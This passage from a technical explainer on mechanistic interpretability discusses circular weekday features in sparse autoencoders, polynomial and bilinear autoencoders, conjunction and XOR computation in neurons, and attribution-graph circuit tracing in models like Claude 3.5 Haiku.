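An SAE could reconstruct a circle from a few latents that span its plane, but several would then have to fire for most days of the week. If each stretch of the circle has its own latent, only one has to fire, which lowers the loss for the same reason that a "blue square" latent does. Engels and colleagues therefore expected a circle to appear in the dictionary as a group of latents with similar directions. They grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and applied their two tests to the result.

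In GPT-2 Small, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. The three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 groups for irreducibility. Few of the other high-scoring groups were easy to interpret. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their method misses them.

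### What models do with the circle

A circle in the activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly, about as many as guessing would get. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the 144 questions about months, Mistral 7B got 125 right and Llama 3 8B got 143.

Engels and colleagues intervened on these two larger models at the word for the starting day. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt that started on that day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mostly on the angle. When they intervened at layer 8 in the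 plane they had found through Mistral's SAE, the new answer led the old one by 2.01 logits (the model's raw scores for the next token) on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task.

This is strong evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but weaker evidence that they do the arithmetic there, by rotating Monday two steps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions about weekdays, months and hours. Both findings can be true, because the intervention changes which day goes into the calculation and would work equally well if the model turned the day into a number before adding.

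### A ring or seven spokes

If the circle is one continuous feature, the positions between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the weekday activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation along this curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line from one day to another, through the middle, made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours.

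Layer 28 is close to the output, though, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, got a different result by intervening at layer 2. As they moved the activation round the circle at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" shifts a weekday's activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
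- **Uncertainty.** "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre, along one day's spoke, rather than round towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations from web text looked scattered across the plane, but most of the scatter came from context shifting all seven days together. With that shift removed, they formed seven clusters.

A line through two of seven exact points contains two sevenths of the data, so on a strict reading of the definition the weekday circle is reducible. It would then be closer to seven mutually exclusive features whose directions lie in one plane, in calendar order. A list of seven unrelated latents would miss that order, which is still informative. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous ones such as colour. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested one numerical quantity, a distribution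 whose mean ran from 300 to 700, and found that steering along the curve kept the output much closer to the target than steering in a straight line.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how SAEs represent curved features in general. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curve. Alternatively, each latent can cover its own stretch. Real SAEs mostly mixed the two, splitting some stretches very finely and covering others several times over. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the dictionary represents the curve as a unit, and steering with one latent can push the activation off the curve.

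### Why a sum can't make "Starbucks"

In Bhalla and colleagues' model the activation is still a sum, with curves in place of some of the directions. Another line of work questions the sum itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of the word "Starbucks", which involves something like "star" and "coffee" but means a company. With "star" at strength s and "coffee" at strength c, an ordinary decoder produces

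x̂ = b_d + s·d_star + c·d_coffee

Whatever s and c are, the result lies in the plane of the two directions. If the activation at "Starbucks" also points partly towards "company", no choice of s and c can reproduce it. Tilting d_star towards "company" doesn't help, because the reconstruction of every mention of a star would then point partly towards "company" too.

The SAE needs another latent. Koromilas and colleagues assume it would be a composed latent for "Starbucks", but a general "company" latent that fires alongside "star" and "coffee" would also work, as long as the encoder can detect the company direction in the activation. The example therefore shows only that the "star" and "coffee" latents can't supply the company direction by themselves, not that sums are inadequate.

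### The polynomial decoder

PolySAE leaves the encoder as it was, so each latent still fires according to a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Only the decoder changes:

x̂ = b_d + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

The linear term y₁ is the usual sum of directions. The quadratic term y₂ adds a vector for each pair of active latents, multiplied by the product of their strengths, and the cubic term y₃ does the same for triples. The values of λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training, and if both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

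Storing these vectors separately would take too many parameters, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and each would need 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. PolySAE instead gives each latent a short list of weights, one for each of 64 shared channels. Each channel multiplies the strength of every active latent by its weight, sums the results, and squares the total. It then adds its own output direction, scaled by that square. The cubic term cubes the totals instead, and the linear term uses the same weights along with many more channels. PolySAE adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE of 25 million, or 2.7%.

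In this example, λ₂ = 1 and the latents "star" and "coffee" each have strength 2 when active. "Star" has a weight of ½ in channels 1 and 2, while "coffee" has ½ in channel 1 and −½ in channel 2. Channel 1 adds the company direction, and channel 2 subtracts it.

| Active latents | Channel 1 total | Channel 2 total | Company direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "star" | 1 | 1 | 1² − 1² = 0 |
| "coffee" | 1 | −1 | 1² − (−1)² = 0 |
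| both | 2 | 0 | 2² − 0² = 4 |

Switching on the "star" latent adds 2d_star, plus four units of the "company" direction if "coffee" is also on. In general, the two latents together add s·c units of "company", where s and c are their activations, so the company direction appears only when both fire.

A single channel can't do this, because squaring its total also produces s² and c² terms, which leave a nonzero output even when only one latent fires. The pairs also can't each have an unrelated direction, because every pair's vector is a mix of the same 64 channels.

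### What the interaction terms achieve

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs on four models with three kinds of SAE: one that caps the number of active latents per token, one that caps it per batch, and the nested Matryoshka kind. They then tested how well the single best latent for a category, such as a news topic or a programming language, identifies it. Averaged over six datasets and the three kinds of SAE, the F1 scores (in %) were:

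| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

PolySAE's average gain over the ordinary SAE is about 8 points, which is large for a small change to the decoder. The gain is smaller for larger models, but with only four models from three families, size may not be the cause. The gain also falls to about 5.5 points when the test can use five latents instead of one, so the ordinary SAE already represented some of what PolySAE puts into one latent, but spread it over several.

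One would expect interaction terms to help most with reconstruction. PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can, so its error should be lower if activations contain many products of features. Its error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The three with lower error all used Matryoshka SAEs, which tend to have fewer composed latents and so might leave more for the interaction terms to capture. The differences are small, as are those in how well the model predicts text from the reconstructions. These results are acceptable if the goal is better latents, but they don't suggest that the ordinary decoder was missing much.

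The gain in F1 must then come from which latents the encoder learns. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the interaction terms absorb variation due to context, so each latent can represent a single meaning. This is plausible, but the constraints on the shared weights may also matter. In their ablations on GPT-2 Small, a polynomial decoder without the low-rank restriction scored 76.0. Adding the restriction cut the parameters by 65% and lowered the score to 75.0, and also forcing the channels' weight lists to be perpendicular to one another raised it to 77.9. Every version in that comparison includes interactions, so it lacks a control that uses the same decoder with perpendicular weights and both λs set to zero.

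### Do the learned pairs mean anything?

The decoder does not simply learn which latents often fire together. Koromilas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the strength of a pair's interaction weights and how often the pair co-occurs. Random weights would also give a correlation near zero, though, so this result does not show that the weights capture anything meaningful. For an ordinary SAE, which has no interaction weights, they used the covariance of the latents' strengths and found a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. That high correlation was expected, because covariance measures something very close to co-occurrence.

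Judging whether the interactions are meaningful therefore requires looking at examples. The strong ones include "Canada" with "oil" at the word "Pipeline" in a report on Keystone, and "administration" with the ending "-ers" at "Administrators". Among the triples, "-ing", "stock" and "invest" interact at "Investing.com". GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs with non-negligible weights on how well text where both latents fire matches the concept they jointly imply, and 12% scored above 0.9. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for pairs that fire together but barely interact, because latents can jointly imply a concept whatever the decoder's weights are. For example, text that activates both "surgery" and "transgender" will usually be about gender-affirming surgery.

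The steering test used 27 combinations taken from PolySAE's own examples, with 12 prompts each. Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of both latents to GPT-2's activations and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases, worsened it in 3, and beat the ordinary SAE's directions on 21 of the 27 combinations. For example, after "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the", the model continued with "Keystone XL" when steered with PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain pipeline" when steered with the ordinary SAE's.

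Koromilas and colleagues steered the model by adding d_Canada + d_oil, without the interaction term. They present the result as evidence that the interaction directions steer the model, but if anything it favours additivity, since adding two well-chosen directions was enough to move the model towards the compound. Whether the quadratic and cubic vectors affect the model's behaviour remains untested.

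### Latents that are quadratic in the activation

PolySAE multiplies latents together after the encoder has found them. Bilinear autoencoders multiply earlier, on the activation itself. In the version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a latent's strength is the product of two weighted sums of the activation x:

f(x) = (l·x)(r·x)

Here l and r are learned lists of weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weight for every pair of numbers in x, so the interactions are between the model's own coordinates (the "input neurons"), not between latents. The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products xᵢxⱼ instead of x. That table is the same for x and −x, so the overall sign of the activation is lost.

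Such latents suit curved features. With two perpendicular directions v and w, the latent (v·x)² + (w·x)² measures the squared distance from the origin to x's projection onto their plane. It fires equally on every point of a circle around the origin in that plane, so one latent can stand for "some day of the week", where an ordinary SAE would use several. Because the latent is equally strong for every day, identifying the day requires looking at where x's projection lies on the circle.

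*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. In the strictest version, each latent is a single square. In the middle one, it is a sparse mix of squares, and in the loosest it can be any quadratic function. Looser versions had lower error, which was likely in advance because each version is a special case of the next. The more telling result is that low-dimensional shapes appeared only when the training favored them. Most latents in the middle version needed at most five dimensions, while those in the loosest used nearly all the available dimensions.

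Only 15% to 50% of individual latents agreed between two autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, though when the penalties were similar, the spaces their latents jointly covered agreed to more than 90%. So bilinear autoencoders probably find something stable in the activations, but how they divide it into latents depends heavily on the settings. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

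### A separate code for how features combine

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes a bolder claim, that models store two kinds of information in the same activations. One is which features are present. The other is how they combine, as when "surprise" implies joy with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis". To capture the second kind, Claflin took an SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B and added a factorization machine, a model that predicts from single inputs and from products of pairs. Its pairwise part is

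½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²]

where fᵢ is a latent's strength and vᵢ is a learned list of weights. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only products of different latents, which PolySAE's decoder doesn't guarantee.

The addition cut the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162, when it was trained together with the SAE. Most of that reduction comes from the factorization machine's linear part, which is another weighted sum of latents, rather than from interactions. When Claflin trained the SAE first and the addition afterwards, the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. For the joint version, he also measured how much the model's predictions change when it runs on the reconstruction. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the pairwise part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

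Claflin's best evidence for the claim is an intervention. He trained a second SAE on the machine's internal values and picked the entry, out of 7,500, that responded most strongly to sentences varying in formality and emotion. Changing this entry's strength affected the scores of four groups of words, including formal emotional ones ("devastated") and casual unemotional ones ("yeah"), and the effect wasn't the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). This tests an interaction directly, but a single entry chosen for its sensitivity, with a modest p-value, is too little evidence for a second code throughout the model.

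### Would a better fit show that the model composes this way?

Neither PolySAE nor Claflin's model shows that products of latents improve the fit by much. Even if a future decoder did, it wouldn't follow that the language model multiplies features. If the "star" and "coffee" features, s and c, are each either 0 or 1, their product s·c equals ReLU(s + c − 1), the same step that picked out blue squares. On such data, two features plus an interaction term describe exactly the same activations as three separate features.

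The two descriptions predict different activations when the features' strengths vary. If both features double in strength, their product quadruples, so the activation turns towards "company". Under the linear behaviour that Olah regards as fundamental, the activation would get longer without changing direction. Researchers could check this on activations without training a decoder.

They could also remove only the s·c part at "Starbucks", leaving "star" and "coffee" in place. If the model then stopped treating the word as a company, later layers must depend on that direction. But the model might have produced the direction by recalling a fact about the word "Starbucks" rather than by combining a star with coffee. Fitting a decoder to the finished activations can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in how earlier layers produced the activations.

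## How MLP layers and circuits compute combinations

To find out how the "company" direction got into the activation at "Starbucks", researchers have to look at the layers that added it. MLP layers are a natural place to start because of their nonlinear step.

### A conjunction in one neuron

An MLP neuron adds up its inputs with learned weights, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. If the features a and b are each 0 or 1, both have weight 1, and the offset is −1, the neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1).

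| a | b | a + b − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron fires only when both features are on, so it computes "a AND b". The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the neuron's output but 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 in the sum before the ReLU, so the ReLU produces the entire interaction.

This works cleanly only because each feature is either on or off. If a can reach strength 2, the neuron outputs 1 even when b is absent, and someone who looked at the examples that activate it might reasonably label it "a".

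A single neuron cannot compute some combinations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a neuron that should fire only when two digits add up to 5. Before the ReLU, its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same digits in the same places. If the neuron fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Olah's neuron for black circles and white triangles failed on the separate code for the same reason. A model can solve this with an intermediate step, such as neurons for particular pairs of digits, whose outputs a later layer adds up.

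### All pairs at once

With one neuron per conjunction, a layer would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of a thousand features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons, as long as only a few features are active at once.

In their construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, all with weight 1, and has an offset of −1, so it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. No neuron represents a particular pair. To read off "a AND b", one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both a and b.

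Suppose there are 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 10%. About ten neurons then read both features in any pair. If a, b and one other feature are on, the average reading for "a AND b" is 1.1 instead of 1, because a tenth of the neurons also read the third feature. If a and two features other than b are on, the reading is 0.2 instead of 0, and if three unrelated features are on, it is about 0.03. These errors are tolerable, but if a and nine features other than b are on, the reading rises to 0.9, which wrongly suggests that b is on.

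In the proof, the noise also shrinks as the layer gets wider. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so halving it takes about four times as many neurons.

The number of neurons the layer needs depends on how its input represents the features. If each feature has its own input coordinate, the number only has to grow like a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the features are in superposition, Hänni and colleagues highlight a figure of roughly m^(2/3), or about 10,000 neurons for the 500 billion pairs among a million features. They also prove that about √m neurons are enough for a single layer if the features' overlapping directions are well chosen. They need the larger number to stack many such layers, because noise from each layer enters the next and extra layers between them have to reduce it.

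All these figures leave out large logarithmic factors. In the proof for separate inputs, the factor is log⁸ m, which is over a billion when m is a million. The theorems describe how the required width grows, but they are a poor guide to what a layer with a few thousand neurons can do. They also assume sparse, on-off features, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of real features fit that description.

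*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that computing m output features takes at least about √m neurons. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of features that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, so applying this lower limit to every pair would require around 700,000 neurons, while the construction above uses 10,000. Shi and colleagues note that the difference between approximate and exact readings doesn't by itself explain why published bounds disagree. The disagreement is probably partly because "every pair" is one fixed task, while the lower limit applies to networks that have to compute a particular selection of outputs. Such a network's weights must encode that selection, and n neurons have only about n² weights.

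The best evidence on whether training finds solutions like these comes from tiny models. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each of its features, which normally takes two neurons per feature, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse, the model shared neurons between them. Shi and colleagues caution that such solutions depend on the architecture and the loss.

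Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents every pairwise AND of its input features. To read off the AND of features a and b, one adds the outputs of the neurons that a and b push in the same direction and subtracts the outputs of the others. A linear probe could therefore find all of these conjunctions, even though the layer is untrained and no later layer uses them.

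### The XOR result

Something similar turned up in a real model. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had claimed that language models that represent two features will often also represent their XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two features is true. Samuel Marks found this so implausible that he ran experiments to refute it, but the results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), supported Shah's claim.

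A linear probe can find "a AND b" by setting a high cutoff on a + b. But no cutoff on any weighted sum of a and b separates the cases where a XOR b is true from the others, for the same reason that no neuron could detect digits adding up to 5. So if a linear probe can read a XOR b, the activation must contain more than a direction for a and a direction for b. Adding a direction for a AND b would be enough, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b).

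Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Each statement had three properties: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He trained linear probes to detect the XOR of two properties (whether exactly one of them holds) from the activations at the final full stop, in layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. A probe that detects only "a or b" gets 75% on XOR, because it is wrong only when both hold. Marks's probes were right nearly every time, even for "Alice" XOR "not", a combination with no obvious use. When he subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and unnegated statements, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR.

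The result doesn't hold everywhere. In the discussion of the post, one reader tested a different model on "Alice" combined with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got over 90% accuracy on each property but at most 75% on their XOR. Another reader found that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

The near-perfect scores may arise because high-dimensional computation makes XORs readable even if the model hasn't learned them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their random-weights theorem could explain the scores, but Marks had already run a control that counts against this. He shuffled LLaMA's weights, which keeps many of their statistics but destroys what the model has learned. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but probes for their XOR no longer beat 75%. A reader's simulation with random ReLU layers had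 more mixed results. XORs were readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature, which may well be true of real activations.

Marks leans towards the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the conjunction, and the probe adds up their weak signals. He finds even this surprising for properties as arbitrary as the ones he tested. One of his readers instead proposed interference. If some attention heads help to carry both a and b, each contributes less to a when b is present, so the model's representation of a differs slightly depending on whether b is present. A probe can use that difference to detect the conjunction as long as it is systematic.

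The model may also compute some XORs because they help. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so combining "not" with other features could routinely be useful. More than one of these explanations could be true, and nobody in the discussion had an experiment that distinguished them.

The XOR directions are weak. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR only from about the sixth onwards. If a probe for *a* is trained on data where *b* is always false, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so the probe puts weight on both directions. On data where *b* is always true, the two are opposites. The directions then cancel if they are equally strong, which reduces the probe's accuracy to chance, but the probe still classifies correctly if the XOR direction is weaker. Marks's probe for truth generalized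 well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, and less well from unnegated to negated ones.

The result is a good reason not to count everything a probe can read as a feature. If every XOR counted, three features would produce four more, and each additional feature would roughly double the total. A feature is something the model can use, and Marks's probes don't show that the model can use any of the XORs. Showing that would require an intervention on an XOR's direction that changes the model's behaviour.

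### Words made of several tokens

Conjunctions are clearly useful to a model when a word spans several tokens. A tokenizer may split "salmon" so that its last token is "mon", which on its own has nothing to do with fish, so the model has to combine it with the tokens before it.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the last position of a multi-token word or name loses information about its individual tokens, as one would expect if the model replaces them with a single representation of the whole word or name. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the model's internal vocabulary as a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors together form a word and the same word may be available in more than one layer.

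Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace the assembly to particular components. This method copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see what changes. In Llama-2-7B, most of the assembly happens in layer 1, in two stages. Attention moves a signal about the word's earlier tokens to its last token, through the tokens in between if necessary. The MLP then combines that signal with the last token's own embedding. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The stages spanned one to five layers in models with one common way of encoding position and five to ten in models with another.

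They also trained a probe that predicts from early activations alone whether the assembly has succeeded. Given one success and one failure, it scores the success higher 94% to 97% of the time. Names seem to work in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer model in which a latent in layer 1 already responded to the token pair "Michael Jordan".

If the same goes for "Starbucks", the "company" direction probably comes from recognising the spelling, which doesn't require features for stars or coffee. The MLP would still be computing a conjunction, but of word pieces rather than meanings.

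### How an attribution graph works

A circuit is the set of features and connections through which a model produces some behaviour. Researchers can build circuits out of SAE latents, but this is difficult because an MLP lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next. The MLP has a nonlinear step, so the effect of one latent on another depends on everything else that is active.

Transcoders avoid this. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation, while a transcoder is trained to compute an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's latents can therefore replace the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from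 2024, has 30 million latents, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

In the 18-layer model, replacing all the MLPs with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those on which the model was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from the others, and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations, both at their values from the original run. The modified model then gives exactly the original output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are different for every input.

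With all this frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold. The influence of a source latent s on a target latent t is then a simple product:

(strength of s) × (d · J · e)

Here d is the direction that s adds, and e is the list of weights that t applies to the residual stream. The matrix J carries a change from s's output to t's input through the frozen attention layers. The influences on a latent add up to its total input, and the latent fires if that total exceeds its threshold.

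The resulting graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They scale the connections into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1, follow all paths to the output, and keep the nodes with the most total influence. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%. They then group latents with similar roles by hand.

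A graph like this contains conjunctions but doesn't mark them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a latent for saying "Austin" receives 0.6 from "Texas" and 0.5 from "say a capital", and its threshold is 0.8, so it needs both inputs to activate. If its threshold were 0.4, either input would be enough, but the graph would show the same two connections with the same weights. To distinguish AND from OR, one has to remove each input separately and check whether the latent still activates.

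### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps.

In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes saying the name of a capital. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed into "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step reasoning.

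The graph describes the substitute model, but Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by setting one group of latents at a time to a negative multiple of its normal strength.

- With "Dallas" suppressed, the "Texas" latents became weaker and "say a capital" hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- With "capital" suppressed, "say a capital" became weaker and "Texas" hardly changed.
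- With "say a capital" suppressed, the model continued with something other than a capital.

They then replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the most convincing of these tests. Suppressing latents can break a computation in many ways, but changing "Austin" to "Sacramento" requires later layers to read a state from that spot and look up its capital. Effects on other latents are weaker evidence because the researchers hold part of the model fixed during an intervention, and the results within that part have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

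The tests also support a conjunction, because the model doesn't answer Austin when "Texas" is suppressed and doesn't name a capital when "say a capital" is suppressed. Measuring the size of the interaction would require a further run with both suppressed, and all four results, including the run with neither suppressed, would have to be on the same scale.

### What a latent reads and what it writes

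A list of the active latents on the Dallas prompt would include "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", but it wouldn't show that "Texas" came from "Dallas" or that the answer depends on "Texas". Researchers can also use the connections between latents to correct the labels on the list.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found a latent that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Based on the texts on which it fired, they had first thought it detected sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 always give such a sum, but so do numbers ending in 7 and 8, and the latent doesn't fire for those. The model needs intermediate steps like this one because no single neuron can detect a sum directly. The latent feeds into latents for sums ending in 5, which also receive input from the latent for 7 and 8.

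Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, while adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise against overinterpreting the exact digits.

Some combinations in these circuits don't need their own latent. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of all sports, while "Michael Jordan" raises basketball and lowers football. These contributions add up in the next-token scores, where basketball gets the highest total. Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller one on the other group. These tests suggest that adding the effects of single features is enough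 here. The addition circuit partly works the same way, with one path estimating that the sum is around 92 and another that it ends in 5, but it also has latents for sums ending in 95 that combine the two before the output.

### What the weights reveal without any prompts

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied what activates SAE latents and what the latents affect, without running text through the model. They compared each latent's reading weights with the input token embeddings to find which tokens would activate it, and its direction with the output weights to find which tokens it promotes. They also calculated how its direction enters the next attention layer, where it can influence which positions a token attends to and which positions attend to that token.

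Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominated. By this standard, latents in Gemma 2 promoted a coherent group of tokens in only about a quarter of cases, more often in the first and last layers than in the middle. The exact share depends on cutoffs set at the median of one layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the share itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents that recognise particular input tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third, while latents that promote particular output tokens rose from nearly none to over half in the last layer.

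To test these readings, they deleted latents on the prompts where they fired most strongly. Deleting a semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the model and layer, while deleting a comparable latent at the same position changed it by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. Deleting latents identified from the weights as important for attention also changed attention far more than deleting comparable ones.

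A description of the texts on which a latent fires can miss what the latent does, because a latent with no coherent tokens on either side may still have a clear role in directing attention. But Liu and Deng's method skips the MLP layers, so it can't show which latents go into a conjunction. The prompts also favour large effects, since each latent was at its strongest in them.

### From one prompt to the whole model

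An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Feature splitting also makes circuits hard to match across prompts. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve.

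The error terms hide part of the computation because they appear in the graph as nodes that influence others but have no inputs and no interpretation. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did. It leaves out inactive latents too, although a combination can depend on a latent being inactive. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" latents, so those latents would be missing from the graph for a question about a familiar person.

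Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, avoid error terms by working with the model's own attention heads and MLP layers. The input to an MLP neuron, before its nonlinear step, is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so they can pass credit for an answer backwards without training a transcoder. They tested this on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". In GPT-2 Small, "Alice" received the most credit on 97% of prompts. The second "Bob" lost the credit it would otherwise have had for promoting itself, but only because it repeats an earlier name; this didn't happen with three different names. A limitation of the method is that its parts are whole components, each of which does many unrelated things.

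Even a complete graph of the substitute model could differ from what the real model does. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one latent influences another in the graph with the effect of deleting the first latent in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed an activation in both models, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

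Multiplying the direction that one latent adds by another latent's input weights gives a connection strength that is the same on every prompt. Most of these connections mean nothing, because directions can overlap by chance. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, but among ten million random directions, the closest to any given one will reach about 0.16. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent for naming games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

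Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and think they may be the main obstacle to understanding models as a whole. They arise because features in superposition overlap, which forces the connections between them to overlap too. The researchers could distinguish real weights from interference weights in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions by training it twice. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Ignoring small weights doesn't work in general, because real and interference weights overlap in size in a more realistic toy model, as they do for the base64 latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Deleting each connection and measuring the loss would work in principle, but ten million latents have about 100 trillion possible connections.

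A cheaper approach is to give more weight to connections between latents that are active together. If V is the raw connection from latent i to latent j, and fᵢ and fⱼ are their strengths, the adjusted connection is

V × average(fᵢfⱼ) / average(fⱼ)

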